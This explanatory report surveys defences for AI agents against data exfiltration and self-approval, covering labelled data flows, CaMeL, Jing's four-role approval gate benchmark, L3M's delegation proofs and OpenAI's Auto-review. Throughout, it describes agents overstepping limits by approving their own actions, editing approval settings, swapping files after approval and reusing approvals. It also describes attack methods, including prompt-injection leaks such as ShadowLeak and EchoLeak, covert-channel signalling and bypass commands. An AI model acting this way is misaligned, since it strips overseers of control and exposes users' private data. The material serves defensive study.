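Data can leave through an allowed destination in several ways. Some services fetch any address a user gives them or forward requests to it, so allowing the service effectively allows every address it can reach. Others host many customers under one domain, so a company that allows a file-storage provider for its own files also allows an attacker's account with that provider. A recipient may also be entitled to some information but not to what a particular message contains, as with the supplier who received other suppliers' bank details in the accounts-payable example.

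The company can reduce the first two problems by listing its own storage area instead of the provider's whole domain and by leaving out services that forward requests. The third problem remains because an address does not show what the recipient is entitled to read.

Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. An allowlist is deterministic because a request to an unlisted domain will not get through if the filter works and covers the path. The guarantee does not extend to data sent to listed domains.

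### Channels other than web requests

Data can also leave through tools. Microsoft's examples include an agent that can write to a public code repository, where anyone can read the result. Emails, calendar invitations and comments on shared documents can also carry data out. Even a DNS lookup can carry data in the domain name being looked up.

A covert channel carries information over a path that nobody designed for communication. If an outsider can observe whether an agent calls a certain tool, the agent can signal one bit by calling it or not. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, and log₂(10⁸) is about 26.6, so 27 such choices are enough to transmit it. An organisation cannot expect to find every covert channel, but it can reduce how much information these channels carry by limiting how many outwardly visible actions an agent takes after reading private data.

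A practical approach is to start with an agent that has no network access, then add only the paths the job needs and put each one behind the policy gate. This is harder when another company hosts the agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find private messages and visit a URL with their contents in it. The request came from the provider's servers, so an allowlist on the company's own network would not have stopped it, and monitoring of the user's browser or company devices might never have shown it. Customers of a hosted agent depend on the provider to filter traffic where the agent runs.

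### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and to anything computed from it. The basic examples in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) use two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A supplier's email has the label {U} and a confidential file has {S}. A summary of both gets the union, {U, S}. A rule on the email tool can then stop it from sending anything marked S outside the company, whatever the text looks like.

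This is difficult with language models because anything in a model's input may influence anything it writes afterwards. Garby and colleagues therefore give a conversation the combined labels of all the messages sent to it. Once a secret file enters the conversation, every later answer counts as secret. The agent can avoid this by reading the file in a separate conversation and bringing back only a labelled result.

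Tallam's session rule, which blocks outside messages once the agent has read confidential files, is coarser. It is easier to enforce because the gate only has to record that the read took place, but it also blocks harmless messages unrelated to those files.

Microsoft lets organisations label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising certain labelled ones, but this protection depends on someone labelling the files correctly. Garby and colleagues' system treats data without a label as public and trustworthy. A company with years of unlabelled finance files would be safer treating them as confidential until someone has reviewed them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 permission systems for agents and finds that those using security labels often let users label their own request but not outside data or tools.

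### A labelled flow through the accounts-payable agent

Suppose supplier A writes to the accounts-payable agent about a late payment and asks for copies of comparable recent invoices. The agent opens A's invoice and one from supplier B, then writes a reply that includes B's prices. The policy allows the agent to read both invoices and to email A.

A label for this case needs more detail than "secret", because A may see its own invoice. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes labels that record where a value came from and who may read it. When the agent combines values *x* and *y* into *z*, the sources add up and the permitted readers shrink to those allowed to read both:

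- Sources(*z*) = Sources(*x*) ∪ Sources(*y*)
- Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*)

A stateless gate decides each request from the request alone. A stateful gate also uses the labels built up so far.

| Step | Sources | Permitted readers | Stateless gate | Stateful gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read A's email | A | Company, A | Allows | Allows |
| Read A's invoice | A | Company, A | Allows | Allows |
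| Read B's invoice | B | Company, B | Allows | Allows |
| Write a reply from all three | A, B | Company | No tool call to check | Records the label |
| Send the reply to A | A, B | Company | Allows: A is on file | Refuses: A is not a permitted reader |

Only the company appears in all three sets of readers, so the stateful gate blocks the email or holds it for approval. If the agent had not opened B's invoice, the permitted readers would still be the company and A, and the reply would go out. Tallam's session rule would have blocked that legitimate reply too if the company classed all invoices as confidential.

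The gate has to treat the reply as depending on everything in the conversation. If the agent opened B's invoice an hour earlier for another task, even a one-line answer to A would inherit B's restriction. Starting a fresh conversation for each supplier avoids most of these refusals.

The record of sources protects against a different harm, in which an email changes the account an agent pays. Garby and colleagues' payment tool would prevent this by accepting only arguments free of untrusted data. In accounts payable, this rule would block nearly every payment, because the amount and often the account come from a supplier's document. The company needs a way to accept an outside value, such as matching the account to the supplier file.

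### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models, so that the one that acts never sees untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines this division with labels. It has three parts:

- A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. It never sees the documents or messages that those steps retrieve.
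- A reading model extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, labels each value and checks the policy before each tool call.

When asked to answer supplier A's question, the planning model might write a program that reads A's message, has the reading model extract the invoice number, looks up that invoice and emails its status to A. If the message also contains an instruction to forward every invoice, the reading model cannot forward them, and the program has no step that does.

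Supplier A can still influence the values that the program uses. If A's message gives B's invoice number, the program will follow its plan, look up B's invoice and prepare to email the invoice's status to A. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the general point that separating the models does not necessarily protect the flow of data. CaMeL relies on labels and policies to protect it. In this case, a label naming B and the company as the permitted readers would stop the email.

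Some jobs do not fit this design at all. If the user asks the agent to carry out the steps in an attached document, the planning model cannot list those steps without reading the document, which the design forbids.

### CaMeL's security and its cost

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material agents read contains injected instructions. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks there and completed a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

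Garby and colleagues found a much higher cost when they reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on. They used 16 tasks and nine attacks, with three repetitions, but some attacked runs did not finish.

| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
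| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The checks stopped the few attacks that still succeeded but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The margins of error are wide, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own. However, they cite a similar fall in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the benchmark's tasks require flows that no secure policy would allow, so some of the lost tasks may be ones that a policy should block.

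The low attack rates with the checks off also need careful interpretation, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call or file read that the plan would never contain. Fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat those attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well labels control data.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 tasks on GPT-5.2 with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Randori lets the plan declare an untrusted value acceptable, which is called endorsement. Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the agent had to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can trace the payment details to the file but can't establish whether the bill is genuine. The false invoice in the accounts-payable example poses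 the same problem.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose it sets a public marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would label the marker as secret, so the marker stays public even though its "yes" reveals that the balance is high. Their own system has a machine-checked proof that covers such leaks, but the proof assumes that someone has labelled the data sources correctly.

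### Several CaMeL agents together

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents: one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly handled an injected instruction from the database as untrusted data. But it then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

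The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it moves between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model in each setting. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. They warn against taking GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

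On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. These tests ran without data-flow policies, so they measure the loss from separating instructions from data. The tighter rules needed to stop supplier A from receiving B's invoice would probably lower task success further.

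### Design rules that bar the combination

A simpler approach is to avoid building an agent that meets all the conditions for an attack like EchoLeak. In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text may be able to make it send the private data out. Removing any one of the three conditions blocks this kind of attack.

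Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Including changes of state extends the rule beyond exfiltration to acts such as payments and deletions.

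The accounts-payable agent has all three properties. The company could let the agent read suppliers' messages and draft replies, but have an employee send them. Microsoft uses this arrangement for Copilot's drafting feature in Outlook, where the user must approve the text and send the email. Alternatively, the agent that answers supplier A could have access only to A's records, so it would have no other supplier's data to disclose.

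These rules are easy to apply at the design stage because they require no labels and no prediction of what an attacker will write, but they have gaps. An agent with private data and an email tool can send the wrong file by mistake, even without untrusted input. Memory or saved files can carry an injected instruction from one session into the next. Several agents that each satisfy the rules can together have all three properties, so a designer has to apply the rules to the whole system.

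### Content inspection and traffic alerts

Content inspection examines text for protected information or suspicious instructions. It can detect a bank account number by its format, but it may miss an encoded number or a reworded confidential plan. Microsoft offers a classifier called Prompt Shields that looks for injected instructions and can alert a company's security staff. Copilot already had a classifier for such instructions, but EchoLeak's email got past it.

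Traffic alerts depend on where data goes, how much leaves and how often, not on its content, so they can work on encrypted messages. In AISI's tests, unusual data leaving a system set off the alarm that ended the runs. A leak like EchoLeak would be much harder for traffic alerts to catch, because a single small request to a familiar Microsoft domain resembles normal use.

Inspection can prevent a leak only if each message is held until the inspection finishes, and this can delay harmless messages. Suppose the accounts-payable agent sends 2,000 emails a day, one of which leaks data, and the inspection flags 95 per cent of leaks and 1 per cent of harmless messages. It will flag about 20 harmless emails a day and will usually catch the leak. If the gate holds flagged emails until a clerk reviews them, about 20 suppliers a day get their emails late. If the gate sends every email at once and the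 clerk reviews the alerts later, no emails are delayed, but the leaked data will have arrived before the clerk sees the alert.

A bank can sometimes return a mistaken payment, but a company that discloses information can't confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy. Sometimes the information can still be made less useful. For example, a service can cancel exposed authentication codes, and supplier B can open a new bank account. Detecting the leak also lets the company stop further leaks and tell B what happened, but supplier A will still know B's prices.

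## Self-approval: an experiment on separating the proposer from the approver

Separation of duties comes from accounting, where one employee requests a payment and another approves it, so the first can't steal without deceiving or recruiting the second. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the practice into computer security. They argued that businesses care more about keeping records correct than keeping them secret. Their two main safeguards against fraud and error were transactions that change data only in approved ways and separation of duty between employees. A workshop that October took up the paper and began work on a model of data integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

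Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also discussed dynamic separation of duty, which depends on who has already acted on an item. Under a dynamic rule, two clerks may both prepare payments, and each may approve only those the other prepared. Software can enforce this only if it has a reliable record of who prepared each payment.

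Control AC-5, *Separation of Duties*, in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to document the duties it separates and to assign system access accordingly. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer audits, and that an organisation should examine all its systems together because a violation can span several of them. The control's stated aim is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", which does not cover two people who cooperate. In August 2025, NIST announced plans to tailor the catalogue to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

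### How an agent can approve its own act

The accounting rule works because the two employees are separate people. An agent and its approver may not be separate in the same way, and the agent can defeat the rule without intending to.

The proposer and approver may share an identity. Agents often work through their principal's account, and if the finance controller runs the accounts-payable agent under her own login, the gate cannot distinguish her approval from the agent's. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) builds an identity check into a system for managing the documents that agents rely on. The author of a document version cannot approve it, even if otherwise entitled to approve documents. The programming interface enforces this rule, so a modified screen or client program cannot skip it. However, the check is off by default, and it only compares two names without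 verifying that each belongs to whoever is using it.

An agent can also route its request through another agent, such as a helper it starts and instructs. The log will then show two names, even though the judgement came from only one agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis that identifies this as the case where the accounting rule fails for agents.

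Finally, the agent may be able to edit the setting that decides whether it needs approval. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, the flaw of that name in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, arose because the agent could change project settings without the user's approval. An agent that gets an "approval required" message during a job may treat the setting as another fault to fix. If the change remains after the job, it is also policy drift.

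### Four roles and 313 cases

Jing, an independent researcher, released the preprint in September 2026. It tests whether software outside the model can keep proposing, approving and executing apart. Jing took the arrangement from the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and another carried them out. The system places four roles between the agent and the operating system:

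- The planner drafts a proposed action.
- The policy gate applies 17 fixed rules and allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. It does not use a language model.
- The executor checks the approval again and then runs the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The gate and the executor are preventive controls, and the auditor is a detective one. An action can reach the gate as an ordinary text command or as a structured request, which gives the file's full path, the arguments and an operation from a fixed list. The same command can be written as text in many ways, so using the structured form means the gate doesn't have to interpret it.

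Jing assumed that the agent is the attacker, or that an attacker has taken it over. The agent can propose anything, alter a file after the gate has approved it, and forge or reuse an approval, but it cannot change the gate, the rules or the log, which sit outside where it can write. Assuming these are protected excludes the Copilot type of flaw, so the results apply only to deployments that protect their settings equally well.

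| Group of cases | Number | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Whether useful tasks still run |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Whether the system stops acts such as deleting protected files |
| Bypass attempts | 122 | Whether it stops forbidden acts written in a form meant to escape the rules |
| Changes after approval and misuse of approvals | 31 | Whether an approval covers only what the approver saw |
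| Faults | 32 | Whether the system refuses to act when, for example, its policy file is missing |

Jing ran these cases through eight variants, B0 to B7, from direct execution with no controls to the complete system inside an operating-system sandbox. Most steps from one variant to the next change several features at once. The exceptions are B6, which only adds a check on a file's exact contents to B5, and B7, which only adds the sandbox to B6. These two steps give the clearest evidence of what a particular control achieves.

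### A rule given only in the prompt

A company could try to avoid these controls by telling the model to ask for approval first. Jing tested that approach by giving Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged a sample of 150 cases five times, and the 2,250 calls produced 2,164 usable answers.

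By Jing's count, the models permitted 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7 per cent of the bypass attempts. Their answers were also inconsistent. Jing set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from their output, yet the five answers to a case agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A company that tried such a prompt once and saw it work would therefore learn little about whether it would work again.

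The models failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, and Jing attributes this to the model reading "please execute this" as authorisation. The other two often asked for confirmation of harmless work. In both cases the model decided whether its own actions needed approval, as Replit's agent did when Lemkin's code freeze existed only in the conversation.

### Why an unanswered request counts as executed

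The 78.1 per cent figure depends on how Jing counted requests for approval. In the system's actual design, a request that nobody answers expires and counts as a refusal. For the headline results, Jing instead counted every such request as executed, assuming that the agent grants its own request, and called this the self-approval model. The alternative, the strict model, counts an action as executed only if the gate allowed it outright or someone explicitly overrode a refusal.

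Suppose a gate allows a share *a* of harmful actions outright and asks about a share *q*. If the approver says yes to a share *p* of those requests, the share of harmful actions that run is:

*a* + *pq*

The strict model sets *p* to 0, which assumes the approver catches every harmful request. The self-approval model sets *p* to 1, which is right for the accounts-payable agent with access to the approval mailbox, because it can answer "approved" to anything it proposes. For a real finance controller, *p* would be between 0 and 1.

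The choice strongly affects the prompt-only results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on permitting dangerous operations and bypass attempts, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7 per cent of all its calls. The prompt had told it to seek approval, so some of these apparent failures may be cases where it followed that instruction. The 32.7 per cent also covers normal work, so it does not show how many dangerous operations the model would have left to a person. The 78.1 per cent is best read as the result when no independent approver answers the requests. An attentive approver would lower that figure, but the figure does not show by how much.

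The same choice makes every system look more convenient than it is. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked for confirmation in 62.7 per cent of its calls on normal work, and someone would have had to answer those requests, yet Jing's comparison counts none of its 30 normal cases as blocked. Jing's gate likewise refused no normal tasks by itself, but it may still have interrupted people.

### What each layer stopped

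For the main comparison, Jing excluded five bypass attempts that the computer could not have run anyway, leaving 117. The measure, effective attack success, is the share of these 117 that the system permitted.

| Variant | Bypass attempts permitted | Effective attack success | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0: direct execution | 115 of 117 | 98.3% | 0 of 54 |
| B2: gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 | 43.6% | 0 of 54 |
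| B5: all four roles | 36 of 117 | 30.8% | 0 of 54 |
| B6: B5 plus a check of file contents | 36 of 117 | 30.8% | 0 of 54 |
| B7: B6 plus the sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% | 6 of 54 |

B4 accepts only structured requests, so only 18 of the attempts applied to it. Jing warns against comparing its 22.2 per cent rate with the others.

The simple gate stopped 64 attempts that succeeded without it. The fuller design stopped another 15, and the sandbox, which relies on the operating system rather than the approval design, stopped another 27. Checking file contents made no difference here because it protects against changes made after approval, which this measure excludes.

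The sandbox succeeded where the gate failed because it confines the running program to certain folders, so a forbidden write fails however the agent phrases the command. A company that copied the four roles but left out the sandbox should expect a result closer to 30.8 per cent than to 7.7 per cent. Jing states this and reports B6 and B7 separately so that readers do not attribute the sandbox's effect to the approval design.

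Even the complete system had a false-allow rate of 23.0 per cent, which corresponds to 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Some of these may be requests for approval that are counted as executed under the self-approval model.

The sandbox also caused the six refusals, which made up 11.1 per cent of normal work. The gate allowed work in the agent's workspace and the computer's temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so some tasks failed after the gate approved them. Using the same list of allowed folders for both should let some of these tasks succeed. The initial count was 11 refusals, but Jing's review found that five were read-only operations that the test had wrongly treated as writes.

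### The modelled sandbox and the real one

The 7.7 per cent for B7 comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. As a check, Jing ran 94 of the bypass attempts through the real sandbox, on a relocated copy of the system. Of these, 66 gave usable evidence about the sandbox, and five of those 66 (7.6 per cent) had a real effect.

The two percentages agree less closely than they appear to. The model had predicted 3.0 per cent for the same 66 attempts. Across all 94, it had predicted five successes, but none of them was among the five that occurred. It evidently made errors in both directions that happened to cancel out in the total.

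A second test gives stronger evidence that the sandbox itself made the difference. Jing ran the same attempts with the sandbox on and off and obtained 88 valid pairs. In 45 of them, switching the sandbox off changed the result from refused to executed, and the reverse never happened. The exact level of protection is uncertain, but the effect is too large and one-sided to be due to chance.

The test also showed that the real sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every disk volume but blocked deletions only on the volume that held the workspace. One attempt deleted a decoy file on another volume without triggering any warning. Under the model's assumptions, a sandbox that blocks a write also blocks a deletion. While the sandbox was off, two of the test attacks reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

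### Approval for exact content, usable once

Approval is useful only if the approved action is the one that runs. Jing's first implementation checked the description of an action but not the file it would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and run the replacement.

The repair uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if anyone alters the data. It works as follows:

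1. The gate computes the hash of the file and stores it with the approval.
2. Immediately before the file runs, the gate and the executor each compute the hash again.
3. If it differs from the stored hash, the executor refuses.
4. If it matches, the executor runs the file and records that the approval has been used.

With the executor's check in place, the system blocked 28 of the 31 post-approval attacks (90.3 per cent), up from 19 (61.3 per cent). Jing also tested seven altered files by real execution. Before the repair, two of them deleted a decoy file. Afterwards, none of the seven ran.

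The fourth step is meant to stop an approval from being used twice. An earlier version blocked only 77.8 per cent of reuse attempts, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100 per cent. The executor itself records the use, so a failure in a later step cannot leave the approval valid. Jing discovered the problem only by replaying an old approval, because the log entries for a reused approval looked ordinary.

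The same method suits payments. Suppose the finance controller approves $12,000 to supplier A for one invoice. Let *x* be the full payment record: payee, bank account, amount and invoice number. The approval stores the hash *H*(*x*) and a serial number *n*. If *U* is the set of serial numbers already used, the payment tool may make a payment *y* only if:

*H*(*y*) = *H*(*x*) and *n* ∉ *U*

It then adds *n* to *U*. If an injected instruction changes the bank account after the controller has answered, the hashes differ and the payment stops. If the bank's reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the used serial number prevents a second payment. Checking *n* and adding it to *U* must be one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies of the payment tool could each find the number unused and both pay.

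An approval hash has to cover every file that determines a command's effect. An approval tied only to the text of Grigorev's "destroy" command would still have matched after the agent swapped the state file. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to software builds in an Amazon system for running agents. An agent may edit a build file, but only a person can approve it. The approval stores a hash of the file, the other files it includes and the scripts it calls, and an edit to any of them cancels the approval. The agent cannot add its own arguments when the build runs.

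L3M's approval can be reused until something changes, whereas Jing's expires after one use. Reuse is sensible for a build that runs twenty times a day and should do the same thing each time. It would be dangerous for a payment, because a second identical payment would lose more money.

### Missing log records

Jing's system logs every decision, execution, receipt and completion. The log was complete when one process wrote to it at a time, but 9.66 per cent of records disappeared when two processes wrote at once, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. Another 12 lines were broken. The damage came from the processes interfering with each other, not from an attack.

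Jing fixed this with a lock that lets only one process write at a time and a command that forces each record onto the disk. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, no records went missing, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. A company running many agents would have to accept that delay or give each agent its own log and merge the logs later.

These losses would have been easy to overlook, because the program that reads the log skipped broken lines without a warning and an auditor would have seen only a shorter log. Numbering each agent's records in sequence would make gaps visible. The losses could also weaken prevention. Jing's system checks the same log to see whether an approval has been used, so a missing record could in principle make a used approval valid again.

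Long logs also slowed the system. Finding a recent approval in a 50,000-line log took about 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to under one millisecond by starting the search from the end of the log. Jing estimated that a few hundred decisions a day would produce that many lines within a month or two.

Total scores can also hide faults. A programming error made the gate reject every request on two of its paths, which looked like stricter security in the results even though that part of the system no longer worked. In the fault tests, the system refused to act in 87.5 per cent of the 32 cases but failed to refuse in the other four, despite a broken component. Jing reports four programming defects, all found by running the benchmark rather than by reviewing the design.

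### How far the results carry

One person designed the system, wrote its rules and chose the attacks. Jing froze the benchmark before evaluating any version and supplies the cases and raw results, so others can check the calculations. The experiment does not show how the system would fare against attacks that someone else devised. The attacks were also a fixed list, whereas a real attacker would study a refusal and try again.

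All the tests ran on one Windows 11 computer. The sandbox's failure to detect deletions shows that such results can depend heavily on the operating system, so a company using Linux would need to run its own tests. Most of the figures also measure what the system permitted, not what then happened to the files.

Jing's comparison with the prompt-only models is less exact than it looks. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 bypass attempts, and the complete system permitted nine of 117, but the models were tested on only a sample of the cases, and Jing took the majority vote of five answers to each. The gap is wide enough that the complete system probably does permit fewer bypasses. The size of its advantage is not reliable enough to quote, particularly since both rates count requests for approval as executed.

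Jing's most important omission for self-approval is collusion between agents, including cases where an agent obtains approval from a second agent that it influences. The experiment shows that a gate and a sandbox can restrain a single agent that tries to approve its own acts, but it did not test whether separating proposer from approver would still work among many agents.

### L3M's rule against granting authority to oneself

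L3M's delegation rules address part of this problem. Each agent holds a grant, which lists what it may do. An agent can issue grants to agents that it starts, but never to itself. As in Tallam's scheme, a new agent's grant must lie within that of the agent that started it. If the starting agent requests more for the new agent, L3M refuses the whole request instead of trimming it. If the accounts-payable agent's grant does not include the right to approve payments above $5,000, no helper that it starts can have that right, nor can any helper of that helper. The agent can still ask a helper for its opinion, but the answer cannot authorize the payment if the gate checks the approver's grant. This is stricter than comparing names, as ContextNest does, because a helper would pass that check by having a different name from the agent that created it.

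Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that no agent can grant itself authority. Unlike Jing's benchmark, which covers only the cases Jing tried, the proof covers every record of grants that agents can produce. However, the proof concerns only one of the system's checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks combine safely but have not proved it.

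The proved limit on the whole tree of agents also does not cover later changes by a person, who can widen any agent's grant. An agent with L3M's broadest permission, which includes unrestricted commands on the host computer, could edit its own grant directly, with only a review step to prevent it. Both L3M and Jing's system therefore depend on keeping the records of authority out of the agent's reach.

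The rule does not prevent collusion between agents that received their authority separately. If the head of finance gives one agent the right to propose payments and another the right to approve them, neither has granted itself authority. The proposing agent can still send the approving agent a misleading explanation or pass on an instruction injected into an invoice. By default, L3M stops two agents with the same parent from writing to each other, but the approver still has to receive the request. Giving it the invoice and supplier file directly, without the proposer's commentary, would give the proposer less opportunity to influence the decision. Even with separate grants, an approving model may make the same mistakes as the proposing one, and a human approver may approve a request without reading it.

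Another way to limit self-approval is to require fewer approvals. L3M lets agents act without review when it can undo the effect or when a person has limited its reach in advance. Eisenach and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each. Using only tools that needed no approval, it had a success rate of 27.0 per cent, about two thirds of the 41.7 per cent it reached when it could also run general commands without review. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, reached 59.5 per cent, though Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

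## Approval by a second model or an uninformed person: OpenAI's Auto-review and two experiments

A separate approver, whether a second model or a person, adds protection only if it can disagree with the agent that proposed the action. This requires independent judgement and enough evidence about the action.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. With Auto-review on, a second agent answers most of the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user.

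### How Auto-review handles a request

Codex works inside a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must request approval for anything else. Before Auto-review, users could answer these requests themselves or choose Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives Codex's requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders, open a new website or use an outside tool that requires approval. It does not review what Codex does inside the sandbox, such as deleting a source file in a folder it is allowed to edit.

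A request is handled as follows:

1. Codex asks to take a specific action outside the sandbox.
2. The reviewer receives that exact action and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not receive Codex's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does.
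4. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely damage. It may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.
5. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. Codex must then find a safer approach or ask the user.

Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can override a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse again.

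Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give two reasons for using a separate model to review the main agent's actions. First, OpenAI trains the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Second, a separate model call makes that decision easier to test and improve.

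### OpenAI's own figures

All the figures below come from OpenAI, which developed the system.

| Measure | Result | Cases tested |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 99.1% | Real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved |
| Overeager actions refused | 90.3% | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations |
| Injected actions refused | 99.3% | Synthetic cases of running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data |
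| Harmful runs detected | 96.1% | Difficult runs from a monitoring benchmark |

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

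The 99.1 per cent figure measures how often the reviewer agrees with people who approved a request. Trębacz and colleagues themselves argue that users approve commands they do not fully understand, so the figure shows that Auto-review rarely rejects requests that users approve, but not that its approvals are correct.

The refusal rates are more informative about safety. The reviewer let through nearly one in ten of the overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user wanted. Its score on injected actions drops from 99.3 to 90.2 per cent if the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these extra misses were not serious enough to refuse. The 96.1 per cent figure also comes from a lenient measure, which counts a run as detected if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, even if it would let other harmful actions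 through.

According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, alongside the reviewer the company requires the sandbox for its own use and has a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Approval fatigue

The main argument for an automated reviewer is that people are poor at reviewing an agent's requests. After answering many requests, they tend to stop examining them, which is known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

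Anthropic's experiment provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was measuring their response to it. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused, while Auto mode, Anthropic's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

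This decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures. About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared about a test environment with none of their own work in it. People protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that performed best in the comparison. Its account does not give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in this test.

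Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off protection. Almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which lets the agent run nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

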